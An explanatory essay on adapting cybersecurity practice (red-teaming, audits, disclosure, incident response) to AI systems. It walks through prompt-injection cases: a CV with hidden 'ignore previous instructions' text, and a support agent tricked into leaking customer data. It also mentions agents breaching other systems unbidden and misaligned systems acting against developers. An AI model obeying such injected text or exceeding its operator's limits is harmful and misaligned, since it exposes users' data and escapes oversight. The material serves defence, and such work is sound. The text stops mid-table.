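# Applying cybersecurity practice to AI systems: incident reporting, auditing and red-teaming

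## Three security practices, and how AI models fail

Cybersecurity means protecting computer systems, and the information in them, from people who have no right to read, alter or disable them. Organisations rely on three practices to do this. They hire red teams to attack their systems and find out where those systems fail. They undergo audits, in which someone who did not build the system examines it against stated criteria. They also report incidents, telling the people affected, and often a regulator, what went wrong.

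AI developers and governments have begun to apply the same practices to AI systems. Much carries over, since AI systems run on ordinary computers that attackers can break into. But the practices developed around software that people wrote line by line and attackers who came from outside. An AI model can also cause harm without a break-in, because of what it learned in training, and the older practices don't obviously cover that.

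### The basic terms

Security specialists classify damage by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that nobody sees information without permission, so an attacker who copies a hospital's patient records breaches it. Integrity means that the information and the system are accurate and complete, and changing the blood types in those records would breach it. Availability means that authorised users can get at the information and the system when they need to, which an attacker prevents by locking the doctors out.

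*Position* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) applies four other frequently used cybersecurity terms to AI. A weakness is a type of fault that someone could exploit, such as failing to check input. A vulnerability is a weakness in a particular system that an attacker could exploit. An attack is a threat that someone carries out. An incident is an event that endangers confidentiality, integrity or availability, whether or not it has caused damage yet.

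The definition of an incident in US law is a little wider. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the incident guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes it in full. It covers events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority", and violations of security policies or acceptable-use policies. This wording does not require a human attacker, but an attacker is behind all seven of the incidents that the guidance gives as examples.

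### One vulnerability, from discovery to patch

Sudo is a program on Linux computers that lets a permitted user run a command with the powers of "root", the account that can do anything on the machine. A rarely used option lets the user pick a different directory to serve as the top of the file system while the command runs. In June 2023, sudo version 1.9.14 changed how this option worked, so that sudo switched into the user's chosen directory while it was still checking whether the user had any permissions. There it read, with root's powers, a configuration file that determined which code it would load. Anyone with an ordinary account could plant their own version of that file and take over the machine.

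The fault had been in place for about 22 months when Rich Mirch, a researcher at the security firm Stratascale, found it. Mirch (2025), in *Vulnerability advisory*, published a dated log of what followed. On 1 April 2025 Mirch wrote privately to Todd Miller, who maintains sudo, and told nobody else. This is coordinated disclosure: the finder first tells those who can fix a vulnerability, and publishes it after an agreed time. The reason for the secrecy is practical. A public warning with no remedy attached mostly helps attackers, who can use the fault at once while everybody else waits for a fix, as CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* explains. (CERT/CC is a long-established centre that coordinates such disclosures.)

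Mirch asked for a CVE number on 7 April and received CVE-2025-32463 the next day. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that began in 1999. The number lets everyone who discusses a fault be sure they mean the same one. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), several kinds of organisation can be authorised to assign numbers, and many of them are suppliers of the products concerned. MITRE, the US non-profit that serves as the programme's secretariat, assigned this one.

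Mirch then waited, asking Miller for updates on 23 April, 6 May, 16 May and 4 June. Miller proposed a patch on 9 June, Mirch confirmed the next day that it worked, and on 23 June it went to the people who package Linux for distribution. The fault became public on 30 June, when Miller (2025) announced it in *CVE-2025-32463*, named the fixed version and credited Mirch. The same day, Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, announced in *USN-7604-1* (2025) that repaired packages were ready.

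MITRE's short catalogue entry, *CVE-2025-32463* (2025), gives the affected versions and a one-sentence description, and classifies the fault as CWE-829, which covers programs that take in code from a place an outsider controls. CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, is a related catalogue of fault types. One type can be the root cause of many vulnerabilities in many products, according to CWE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, and the types are listed to teach programmers to stop producing them.

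The entry also has a severity score of 9.3 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10, with scores of 9.0 and above counted as critical. A string of codes lists the factors behind the score. The attacker must already be on the machine but needs no special rights and no help from another user, and a successful attack does serious damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk", and the score does not reflect how likely anyone is to try the attack.

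The patch was small. Miller removed the code that made the early switch and restored the older behaviour. When Mirch ran the same attack against the new version, the attack failed. So the fault had an exact location in the code and a known range of affected versions, and one test showed that it was gone. But the patch protected only the machines on which somebody had installed it. On 29 September 2025, three months after the fix came out, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the fault to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use.

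### What a red team, an auditor and a response team hand over

NIST's glossary defines a *red team* as a group authorised to imitate what a real adversary could do to an organisation. Its purpose is to show what damage a successful attack would cause and which defences hold up. A red team given an ordinary employee's account and two weeks might well try the sudo fault on any machine still running an old version. At the end, it reports what it tried and which routes worked, in enough detail for the defenders to repeat the attack and then close the route.

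An auditor starts from a list of requirements, which may come from a law, a published standard or the organisation's own policy. Suppose the policy is that staff install critical patches within 14 days. The auditor asks for the inventory of machines, picks a sample, checks which version of sudo each one runs and when it was installed, and reads the records of any exceptions. The auditor then writes an opinion on whether the organisation met the requirements, with the evidence and a list of failures. An audit depends on auditability, the degree to which a system keeps the records and allows the access that the auditor needs. If nobody logged the installation dates, the auditor has little basis for judging whether staff met the 14-day deadline.

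The incident response team acts when something has gone wrong, or seems to have. According to Nelson and colleagues, it starts with triage, checking that an incident really occurred and judging how bad and how urgent it is. The team then reconstructs the order of events and looks for the root cause. It contains the incident to stop it spreading, and eradicates it by deleting malicious software, disabling stolen accounts and closing the vulnerabilities the attacker used. It then restores systems from clean copies.

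These aims can conflict. A team that keeps watching an intruder learns more about the intrusion, but the intruder may get into other systems in the meantime. During the response, the team notifies customers, regulators or the police as law and contracts require. Afterward, it writes a report on the incident, the response and the lessons. When NIST published its 2012 guidance, a team could usually finish all this in a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

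### How a language model comes to behave as it does

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It contains numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Before training, the weights are random, so the model produces gibberish. Training software feeds the model real text, compares its prediction of the next token with the token that came next, and adjusts all the weights very slightly so that the right token would have been more probable. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of the model's own answers. This second stage shapes how a chatbot behaves toward users, including its tendency to refuse certain requests.

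Nobody writes down the model's behaviour at any point. A programmer can read the ordinary code around the model, but that code carries out the same arithmetic whatever the question is. Mirch could find where sudo's lines for checking a user's permission went wrong, but a model has no line that decides whether to refuse. Its refusals come from all the weights together. Researchers have learned something from studying weights, but nobody can read them like a list of rules. Refusal is therefore a tendency, which may be very strong for requests that resemble the training examples and much weaker for oddly phrased ones.

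Internal fragility here means a model's tendency to fail on some inputs or in some situations because of what it learned, without anyone breaking into a system.

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in steps. The model outputs text requesting an action, such as opening a file or running a command. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the task is done. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may delete a file by mistake before anyone can intervene.

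### Attacks on models

Attackers can exploit AI models in several ways. An adversarial example is an input altered to change the model's output, such as a photograph with changes too slight for a person to notice that cause an image classifier to label it wrongly. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. Model theft is copying a model without its owner's consent. Bieringer and colleagues match these attacks to the traditional security properties they violate. Adversarial examples damage integrity, poisoning damages integrity or (if performance drops far enough) availability, and theft breaches confidentiality.

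Two other attacks are common against language models. A jailbreak is input from a user that makes a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, the user might ask for forbidden instructions as dialogue in a play. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, such as an email, and the model follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose system asks a model to score each CV against the job requirements. One candidate has added hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The recruiter using the system is the victim of this attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

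### With and without an attacker, with and without a break-in

Two questions separate most of the cases. Was there an attacker? And did anyone, or anything, break into a computer system?

| | Break-in | No break-in |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker** | A thief enters a developer's servers and copies a model's weights. | A user jailbreaks a chatbot, or a job applicant hides instructions in a CV. |
| **No attacker** | An agent enters another company's system in the course of a task, though nobody asked it to. | A chatbot gives a harmful answer to an ordinary question. |

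The theft of the weights is a familiar kind of problem in cybersecurity. It is an external compromise, in which someone without permission gains access to, alters or disables a system or its data. The thief may have used a flaw much like the one in sudo, or an employee's password, and the response team knows what to do about either. The stolen file is more valuable because it is an AI model, but little else about the case is different.

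A model can give a harmful answer without any security breach. Suppose a parent asks how much of a painkiller is safe for a small child, and the model gives an adult dose. The servers are running normally and no intruder is on them. The definition of integrity could be stretched to cover this case, since integrity means accuracy, but then every mistake a model makes would be a security incident and the term would stop being useful. The broader term "AI flaw" does cover it, because it means any property of an AI system that can lead to harm or unwanted behaviour, whether or not an attacker is needed.

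The agent that enters someone else's system is a stranger case, because the two companies involved see it differently. For the company whose system it entered, this is an ordinary intrusion. It fits the legal definition, since the agent had no lawful authority to be there, and the response team can contain it in the usual way. The company running the agent may find nothing wrong with its own computers, because the cause is in how the model behaved. Such a case can be a control incident, in which an AI agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that breach limits set by its operator. US agencies call this an "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence".

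Guidance for response teams does not yet fully cover that case. In slides from May 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) lists three roles that AI can have in an incident. It can be the target, a deceiver (writing more convincing phishing emails, for instance), or a force-multiplier that lets one side do more. In the second and third roles, the AI works for an attacker or a defender. An agent that breaks in on nobody's behalf fits none of the three very well. Nelson also asks the audience which actual incidents would justify new guidance.

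Some cases don't fit a single category in the table. An attacker may be able to poison a model just by posting misleading text on a public website and waiting for a developer to collect it. Months later, an ordinary user asks an ordinary question and gets a harmful answer. Anyone who investigates that answer will correctly find no break-in but will miss the attacker.

### Why prompt injection is hard to place

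Prompt injection is in the top right of the table, with an attacker and no break-in. It is hard to classify because an outsider causes it, as in a security problem, but it works because of the model's internal fragility, which the security team cannot patch.

David C's title compares prompt injection with SQL injection. Websites use SQL to query their databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a form, perhaps in the surname box, and the database executes it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database treats whatever is typed in the box only as data. A language model has no such separation, because the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV reach it as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to give more weight to the real instruction, or mark off the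 CV as data. Both make the attack harder, but neither fully separates instructions from data. David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special powers that someone without those powers tricks into acting for them. Sudo fit that description fairly well in 2025, since it had root's powers and an ordinary user could get it to load any code they liked. Miller fixed sudo by removing the code responsible. Nobody can do that to a model, so David C advises limiting what a successful trick can achieve. For example, a model that reads emails from strangers should have no more power than one would give those strangers.

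Many agents do have more power than that, and incidents involving them are harder to classify. For example, an assistant with access to a company's mailbox might read an incoming message with hidden instructions and forward a confidential contract to the sender. A person without permission now has the contract, which is what external compromise means, even though no one stole a password or exploited a bug in the mail server. If the company files the event under security, investigators will search the network for an intruder and find none, but if it files the event under model behaviour, they may never ask who sent the email.

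There are three main views of how cybersecurity practices should change for AI. One is that AI systems are software with some new faults, so organisations should extend their existing practices to cover them. Another is that AI flaws differ so much from software bugs that they need their own reporting and disclosure system. Bieringer and colleagues take this view of AI security and call the attempt to apply existing methods "doomed to fail". The third is that the model itself can cause incidents, so its developer should monitor it and report any breach of its limits, even if no outsider was involved.

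## The case for extending existing cybersecurity practice

Most of an AI product is ordinary software. A customer-service chatbot has a web page, a login system, a database of orders, and code that passes text between these and the model. Security teams have defended systems like that for decades. People who want to extend existing practice think these teams should learn about the model, which is new, and otherwise keep their current procedures.

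### A workshop in 2022

In July 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a Stanford programme on technology policy held a workshop on vulnerabilities in AI. The participants included security staff, lawyers, officials and researchers who attack models. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reports what most participants agreed on.

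AI vulnerabilities are unusual in several ways. They come from the interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, so they are hard to predict before training has finished. Removing one may mean retraining the model, which can be expensive, can make the model worse at its normal work, and may not succeed. Some organisations retrain constantly or run slightly different copies of a model on many devices, so an attack or a fix that works on one version may fail on another. People also disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. For example, wearing sunglasses makes a facial recognition system less accurate, but it would be odd to call that an attack.

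Despite this, the participants thought that CVE numbers, CVSS scores and coordinated disclosure were probably broad enough for many types of AI vulnerability, and they were not persuaded that AI needed separate processes. The report's broad definition of a vulnerability, taken from CERT/CC, helps their case. It covers any conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a security policy, even an unwritten one, and lists software defects as only one of the causes.

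The participants took the same approach to the law. The main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, often depends on whether somebody gained access without authorisation, and a user who jailbreaks a chatbot may have been authorised to log in. The participants still advised against creating a new offence of "AI hacking", because they expected it to cover too much and wanted to see first how the courts applied existing law.

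The recommendation was cautious. It was to "actively experiment" with extending existing processes, and it came with a warning against making a security team responsible for AI without extra training and resources. The participants also had little evidence to draw on, because most known attacks on modern AI models had happened in research settings, and companies that saw real attacks rarely disclosed them.

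### Attackers take the easiest route

Three years later, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) made a fuller argument in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. They call AI red-teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of cybersecurity red-teaming, meaning the same activity applied to a new technology. Several of them work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, so they are recommending methods that their own institution helped develop.

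The argument for extending existing practice starts from the adversary that a red team imitates. A real adversary wants something, such as customer records, and will use any part of the system to get it. If tricking the chatbot fails but an administrator's password is easy to guess, the attacker will guess the password. To imitate the attacker properly, a red team has to test both the model and the servers, because testing only the model would miss the weak password and testing only the servers would miss an email that hijacks the AI agent.

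Chatbots, self-driving cars and AI agents all have one or more models inside many layers of traditional software. Sinha and colleagues expect vulnerabilities in complex systems to come mainly from how the parts depend on each other, since parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Engineers can also build a secure system from insecure parts if they put the right controls around them. This ability to secure insecure parts matters more for AI, because it may never be possible to fully prevent prompt injection in the model itself.

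Finally, security teams already have methods and tools that AI testers mostly lack. One method is threat modelling, in which testers write down who might attack, what the attackers want, what resources they have and how they usually work, and then test the routes they would be likely to take. Much jailbreak research skips this step. A researcher may show that a model can be prompted to give forbidden instructions without checking whether a web search would have found them faster. Security teams also have mature tools such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, each of which combines many attack programs that work together. The free tools for attacking models are largely research code, which is often not regularly maintained.

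The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) makes a similar case in *AI Red Teaming*. It classifies AI red teaming as a subset of software testing and evaluation, a practice more than four decades old, and tells AI evaluators to "avoid reinventing the wheel".

### What the two kinds of red team write about

Sinha and colleagues support their argument by comparing 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on cyber red-teaming. The papers come from an earlier review that six of the seven authors also worked on. They sort the papers by the stages of a red-team exercise that each one mentions. Before the exercise, the team and its host agree on what to test and how (pre-engagement). The team then maps the target's machines and services (scanning), works out which weaknesses look useful (vulnerability analysis) and uses them to get in (exploitation).

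All 99 AI papers describe someone exploiting an AI component, but none reports any pre-engagement work, scanning, vulnerability analysis or exploitation of ordinary software. The 69 cyber papers cover the stages of an exercise much better, though none describes a team exploiting an AI component.

The split is very clean, probably in part because of how the papers were sorted. A paper about attacking a model is likely to be classed as an AI paper for that reason alone. Papers are also an imperfect guide to practice, since a company's red team may agree on rules and scan the network every time without anyone publishing an article about it. The comparison is therefore good evidence that two groups of researchers write about different things, but weaker evidence about what working teams do.

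*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) also argues that AI red-teaming concentrates on flaws in individual models and has drifted away from red-teaming's original purpose as an exercise in critical thinking. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* describes cybersecurity red-teaming as "relatively mature and well-understood" and the definition of AI red-teaming as "fuzzier".

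### Rules of engagement

Pre-engagement is an important stage of cyber red-teaming, in which the team and the organisation it will attack agree on rules of engagement before the work starts. For a bank, the rules might allow the team to attack the website and the staff email system but not the cash machines, require it to stop if it reaches real customers' accounts, and say whom it should call if something breaks. They also settle what the team will report and when it may publish. They give the team legal protection too, since breaking into the bank's systems without permission would be illegal.

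Sinha and colleagues set out duties for the host and the red team. The host defines the scope and the threats it cares about, protects testers who act in good faith, and lets them publish after a grace period. The red team stays within the agreed limits, puts the host's goals first and discloses what it finds responsibly. If they have agreed that the host will handle coordinated disclosure, the host keeps the team informed, and the team follows up if nothing happens.

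Leading AI developers' usage policies often don't protect researchers who test models in good faith, and researchers often skip the disclosure steps that are usual in cybersecurity. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a method for getting models to reproduce their training data. The researchers who found it told OpenAI, which patched its models. Google later released models with the same vulnerability, which better coordination might have prevented.

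Some of the rules would need additions for AI. Few people who scan networks for a living have needed protection from disturbing material, but a red-teamer may spend weeks reading such material produced by a model, as content moderators do. The recommended additions are to limit that exposure and offer support afterward.

### Adapting incident response

On paper, the extension has gone furthest in incident response. It starts from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, which lists the results a security programme should achieve and groups them under six "functions". NIST's 2012 guidance described a cycle of four phases that a separate team worked through when an incident occurred. The 2025 revision by Nelson and colleagues, SP 800-61 revision 3, uses the six functions instead. Govern, Identify and Protect cover continuous work that also prepares an organisation for incidents, while Detect, Respond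 and Recover cover the response itself. Staff pass on lessons as soon as they learn them, rather than waiting for a meeting at the end of the response.

The revision also leaves out most of the practical detail in earlier versions. Nelson and colleagues explain that the details now change too often, and vary too much between technologies, for one fixed document to cover them all and stay current. This makes the revision fairly easy to adapt, because other organisations can supply the details for their own technology.

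The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open, has extended incident response practice to AI. Its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) covers the functions of incident response one at a time.

| Function | Its general purpose | Some of what CoSAI adds for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policy and responsibilities | Decide who may put new model weights into use; write suppliers' duties into contracts |
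| Identify | Know the systems and their risks | Keep an inventory of models, datasets, prompts and connected tools |
| Protect | Put safeguards in place | Encrypt saved copies of models; filter inputs and outputs; restrict access to the model |
| Detect | Find and analyse possible attacks | Log prompts, outputs, retrieved documents and every use of a tool |
| Respond | Act on an incident | Switch to a safe earlier version; disable an agent's tools; revoke leaked keys |
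| Recover | Restore normal operation | Rebuild or retrain from a trusted copy; test for robustness and bias before relaunch |

Much of this is what a competent security team would already do for a server, but the logging is different. An investigator can often find out what an ordinary program did by running it again with the same input. A language model may give a different answer the second time, so if nobody saved the original output, it may be lost for good. CoSAI therefore recommends keeping the raw text of inputs and outputs, the operator's instructions to the model, the model's version, and a session number that links these records. It acknowledges that storage is limited and that organisations will have to decide in advance what to keep.

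The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, presents its AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS) as an overlay on SP 800-61 rather than a replacement. The scheme has two criteria for any AI system. Observability is whether the people running the system can see what it is doing and why. Controllability is whether they can stop the part that is going wrong without stopping everything else. Observability corresponds to detection and analysis in SP 800-61, and controllability to containment and recovery.

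Responders usually contain an incident by isolating a server, a network or an account. With an AI agent that uses several outside services, they may not know which part to isolate, so they shut down the whole system, which also stops the business. The AI Safety Institute wants designers to build in finer controls from the start, so that responders can disconnect one data source, block one tool or swap in another model. Responders would operate these controls through a separate channel that a misbehaving agent can't affect.

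It also expresses the hope that AI will eventually work out the causes of incidents and contain them before any human steps in. This is much more speculative, and the scenarios illustrating it are hypothetical. CoSAI also recommends using AI to help with investigations, but warns that attackers may target the AI tools investigators use.

### A hijacked customer-service agent

In a hypothetical case, a furniture shop uses an agent to read customers' emails, look up their orders, issue small refunds and reply. An email complaining about a late sofa also contains an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, to look up the last 400 orders and send the customers' names and addresses to an outside account, and the agent follows it.

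The shop's monitoring software raises an alert because one session has made 400 lookups, when most make two or three. The analyst on duty opens the session's log and reads the email, the agent's output and each tool call in order. Without the log, the analyst would see only that an authorised account had queried the database and sent an email, as it routinely does. Triage is quick because personal data has reached someone with no right to it, which is a breach of confidentiality and therefore an incident under the existing definition, whether or not the model "malfunctioned".

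The analyst first copies the logs, the agent's instructions and the contents of its memory, because CoSAI advises preserving evidence before containment. Then the analyst disables the lookup and email tools. The agent can still draft general replies for staff to check and send in the morning, so the shop doesn't have to close its help desk.

CoSAI's sample playbook for prompt injection branches according to how the instruction entered the system. If it came from a user's message, responders suspend the session. If it came from a document the model retrieved, they filter or remove the document. If it was in the agent's own configuration, they take the agent offline. A hostile email is partly like a user's message and partly like a retrieved document, so the analyst suspends the session, quarantines the email and searches the mailbox for others like it.

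Eradication is harder because the model will still follow some hidden instructions even after the team deletes the email and clears any trace of it from the agent's memory. The shop can't patch that, but it can change the software around the model. A programmer rewrites the lookup tool so that it returns only the orders of the verified customer who wrote in, and restricts the email tool to replying to that customer. The next hidden instruction may fool the model just as badly, but the sender will see only their own order history. They might still talk the agent into a small refund they don't deserve, and the shop may decide to accept that risk. The new restrictions are ordinary code, which the programmer can check about as reliably as Mirch checked the repair to sudo.

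To recover, the shop asks a red team to send the original email again, along with reworded versions. The team tries each one many times, because a model that doesn't follow the email's instructions once may follow them on the next attempt. Staff then switch the tools back on one at a time and watch the logs more closely than usual. Meanwhile, the shop's lawyers work out whom to notify, since laws on breaches of personal data still apply when the leak came through an AI system.

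The shop may then have trouble finding out who was responsible. In one of the AI Safety Institute's scenarios, a manufacturer's planning agent reads a report containing a hidden instruction and ships goods in the middle of the night without authorisation. The model's developer replies that the model is normal, the agent's supplier cites an "unexpected command", and the investigation stalls. A furniture shop that rents its model from one company and its agent from another could easily get the same answers. Nelson and colleagues already advise organisations to set out in contracts what each outside provider must do in an incident, and CoSAI applies that advice to model suppliers. The existing rule seems to need no change here, as long as organisations follow it before an incident occurs.

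### If AI and software differ in kind

Some specialists think that existing cybersecurity practice is the wrong starting point for AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security* describes AI red-teaming as fundamentally different from traditional security work because it tests a model's behaviour, decisions and outputs rather than networks, software and infrastructure. People who hold this view have proposed separate centres for coordinating disclosure and separate bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws). Some also fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly.

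Sinha and colleagues reply that even if AI and software differ in kind, their vulnerabilities don't, because attackers will use whichever is easier to exploit. They add that security teams have absorbed big changes before, such as the internet, cloud services and household devices that go online. The awkward features of AI aren't entirely new either. Security teams already test programs whose source code they can't read and live with some flaws that nobody can fully patch, such as the Spectre family of faults in processors.

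Attackers don't care whether a flaw is in a model or in the software around it, so red teams should test both. But this doesn't show that both kinds of flaw belong in the same catalogue, or that CVE numbers and severity scores suit flaws in models.

The reply also applies only when there is an attacker. When a model gives a parent the wrong dose of painkiller for a child, there is no adversary to imitate and no route to block. Sinha and colleagues do consider such cases, and advise red teams to consult psychologists or sociologists about psychological harm, and chemists or virologists about weapons. That advice is sensible, but it means much of the expertise comes from outside cybersecurity, which weakens the case for putting the work inside a security team.

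Incident response is even less suited to slow and scattered harms. A model that screens job applications might mark older candidates down slightly. No single decision would look wrong, and no alert would go off. The pattern would appear only when someone compared thousands of decisions, which incident response teams don't normally do. Several participants in the 2022 workshop anticipated this problem, telling Musser and colleagues that AI vulnerabilities were in some important respects more like algorithmic bias than like traditional software vulnerabilities.

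It is less clear whether existing cybersecurity practice covers an agent that breaks its limits without any attacker. Sinha and colleagues compare such an agent to an insider threat, such as an employee who misuses legitimate access. The comparison is useful because companies already restrict what employees can reach and keep records of what they do. But Sinha and colleagues discuss it only briefly. In September 2025 they judged that misaligned systems, those that act against their developers' intentions, posed very little risk or misbehaved only in artificial tests. US agencies have since given such events their own name.

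Adaptations of incident response also offer little guidance on unsafe AI behaviour that involves no intruder. The AI Safety Institute defines an AI incident broadly enough to include such behaviour, though it expects many of these cases to look like ordinary security incidents at first. CoSAI has a category called "Rogue Agentic AI", with the example of an agent that closes a curtain when the user says "thanks", but all six of its sample playbooks are for attacks.

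## The case for a separate reporting and disclosure system for AI flaws

Rich Mirch had one obvious person to tell when he found the fault in sudo. Someone who finds a wording that gets past the refusals of several companies' chatbots has a harder time knowing whom to tell, because the same wording may work on models they haven't tried. In the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, said that some people who find AI flaws keep quiet because they don't know where to report them, some email a single company, and some post the flaws on social media before anyone else can.

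Two groups of researchers want a new system for reporting AI flaws. Bieringer and colleagues think existing systems cannot be adapted. Longpre and colleagues would borrow heavily from cybersecurity practice but apply it to much more than security problems.

### What the existing forms leave out

Bieringer and colleagues think that neither a form for harm caused by AI nor a form for software vulnerabilities is adequate for reporting attacks on AI systems.

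Draft standards for reporting harm from AI build on a list of 29 fields from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The fields record details such as who suffered harm and what kind, but none covers the attacker or the attacker's ability to exploit a weakness. If thieves learned to disguise stolen-card payments so that a bank's fraud-detection model approved them, the form would have a place for the bank's losses but none for the disguise, which other banks would most need to know about. The recipient also couldn't judge how widely to share the report, since a warning to other banks might reach other thieves.

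Cybersecurity forms cover vulnerabilities, but they are written for products that other people can inspect. Anyone who doubted Mirch's report could install the old version of sudo and run the attack. AI companies often keep their models and training data secret, so an outsider may be unable to reproduce a failure or check someone else's report. This is partly a problem with online services in general. As Longpre, Zhu and colleagues point out in *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on a new reporting tool, users of these services often can't see which version they are using, and a flaw may be impossible to reproduce once the company changes the service.

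It is also unclear who should fix an AI flaw. A CVE entry describes a vulnerability in particular products, which their makers would normally fix. But most known attacks on AI aren't tied to one model. Adversarial examples, for instance, work on many kinds of model, so an entry saying that one more model is vulnerable to them would be of little use. Bieringer and colleagues would rather collect evidence of which attacks people are carrying out, and against what. Even with that evidence, the cause may be in data that one company collected, weights that another released or code that a third wrote, and it may be impossible to prove which. Teams already tend to assume that security is some other team's job, and uncertainty about the cause makes that easier to assume.

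The consequences of a flaw depend on where the model is used. If an attacker makes a vision system confuse red with green, a self-driving car may crash, while a supermarket checkout may charge for the wrong apples. A useful report therefore has to describe the product as well as the model.

Companies handle a serious software vulnerability slowly and carefully, involving engineers, security staff, lawyers and press officers. This works because such events are fairly rare. An attack on a model may consist of a single altered input, and there are countless ways to alter an input, so attacks could soon overwhelm the same procedure. Coordinated disclosure also gives the supplier time to write a patch, but for many AI flaws nobody knows how to write one.

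### The independent body

Bieringer and colleagues propose an independent organisation to receive reports about AI security. Each report would list the system's components and their origins, its intended use and its defences. The reports would be machine-readable because people could not read them all. Companies would also pool the harmful inputs they had collected and release them in batches, called disclosure datasets, which every developer could use to strengthen its next model.

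The organisation would also try to share information about flaws without requiring companies to reveal their models. Suppose a string of text makes a company's model repeat private training data. The company could identify what makes the string work, and the organisation could confirm that the same trick works on a public model. Other developers could then test their own models. This depends on finding the true cause, which Bieringer and colleagues admit may be hard or even impossible.

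They want the organisation to hide the identity of those who report, publish sensitive information only in aggregate and submit to regular audits. They considered a government agency but were put off by MITRE's warning in April 2025 that US funding for its vulnerability catalogue was running out. They also rejected insurance companies. They don't say who would pay for the body they prefer.

AI agents make flaws harder to report and trace. When a chatbot gives a bad answer, the person reporting it can often copy the conversation. An agent's harmful action may depend on what it found on a website, which tools it had and what another agent had sent it. Several models from different companies may also be involved, which makes the cause even harder to trace. Bieringer and colleagues knew of no reporting procedure that captured this much context.

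AI developers may also be unable to see incidents involving agents that run on downloaded models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models to power a worm, a program that spreads itself from one device to the next. The worm changed its strategy as it spread. Because the models ran locally, no AI company would see the worm's activity in its logs, and a system that relied on developers to report incidents would probably miss it. Matias and Zhang call for independent incident reporting for this reason.

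"Doomed to fail" is still too strong. Bieringer and colleagues find five simple shortcomings and three complex ones. Their remedies for the simple ones include collecting more information and making reports quicker to file, and an existing organisation could do both. The complex ones are secrecy, ownership, and working out what a report must contain so that other companies can tell whether they are at risk. Solving these depends partly on further research, and a new organisation would face them too. The argument is a good one against using today's forms unchanged, but weaker against adapting them.

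### Borrowing more from security

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, had already proposed a version of coordinated disclosure for any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and limits. A year later, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in a paper that shares its title with Longpre's talk. Its 34 authors include lawyers, social scientists and AI researchers, as well as people from CERT/CC and from companies that run bug bounties. They make three proposals:

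- Outside researchers should report AI flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules of engagement.
- Developers should run disclosure programmes that accept more than security flaws, and should protect researchers legally.
- A coordination centre should pass each report to everyone it affects.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues define a flaw in nearly the same words as CERT/CC's broad definition of a vulnerability, but the policy violated can concern safety or other undesirable effects as well as security. Under this definition, recommending the wrong dose of painkiller counts as a flaw, since the chatbot's developer surely has at least an unwritten policy against such advice.

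Longpre's main complaint about security practice is that it covers too few kinds of flaw. People who look for conventional bugs in major software usually have legal protection, a place to send reports and some prospect of payment. Google alone paid researchers $12 million in a single year. When Longpre gave the talk, people who looked for AI flaws outside security had almost none of this. Provision is patchy even for security flaws in AI. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that only 18% of 264 AI vendors explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities in their disclosure policies.

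The two papers disagree about how much AI reporting can borrow from cybersecurity. Bieringer and colleagues think that attacks on AI break the assumptions behind security reporting, while Longpre, Klyman and colleagues think the basic method is sound and AI companies have yet to adopt it fully. Bieringer and colleagues also want a system designed for attacks, whereas Longpre, Klyman and colleagues want one that takes reports of attacks, bias and bad medical advice. The disagreement can't be total, because Sean McGregor, who works on the AI Incident Database, is an author of both papers.

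### A flaw in three companies' models

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel describe what goes on the standard form. To take an invented example, a researcher might use it to report that rewording requests in a certain style gets chatbots from companies A, B and C to write scam messages they would normally refuse to write.

| Field | The researcher's entry |
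|---|---|
| System | The three chatbots, with the version of each and how the researcher reached it |
| Timestamps | When the researcher ran the tests |
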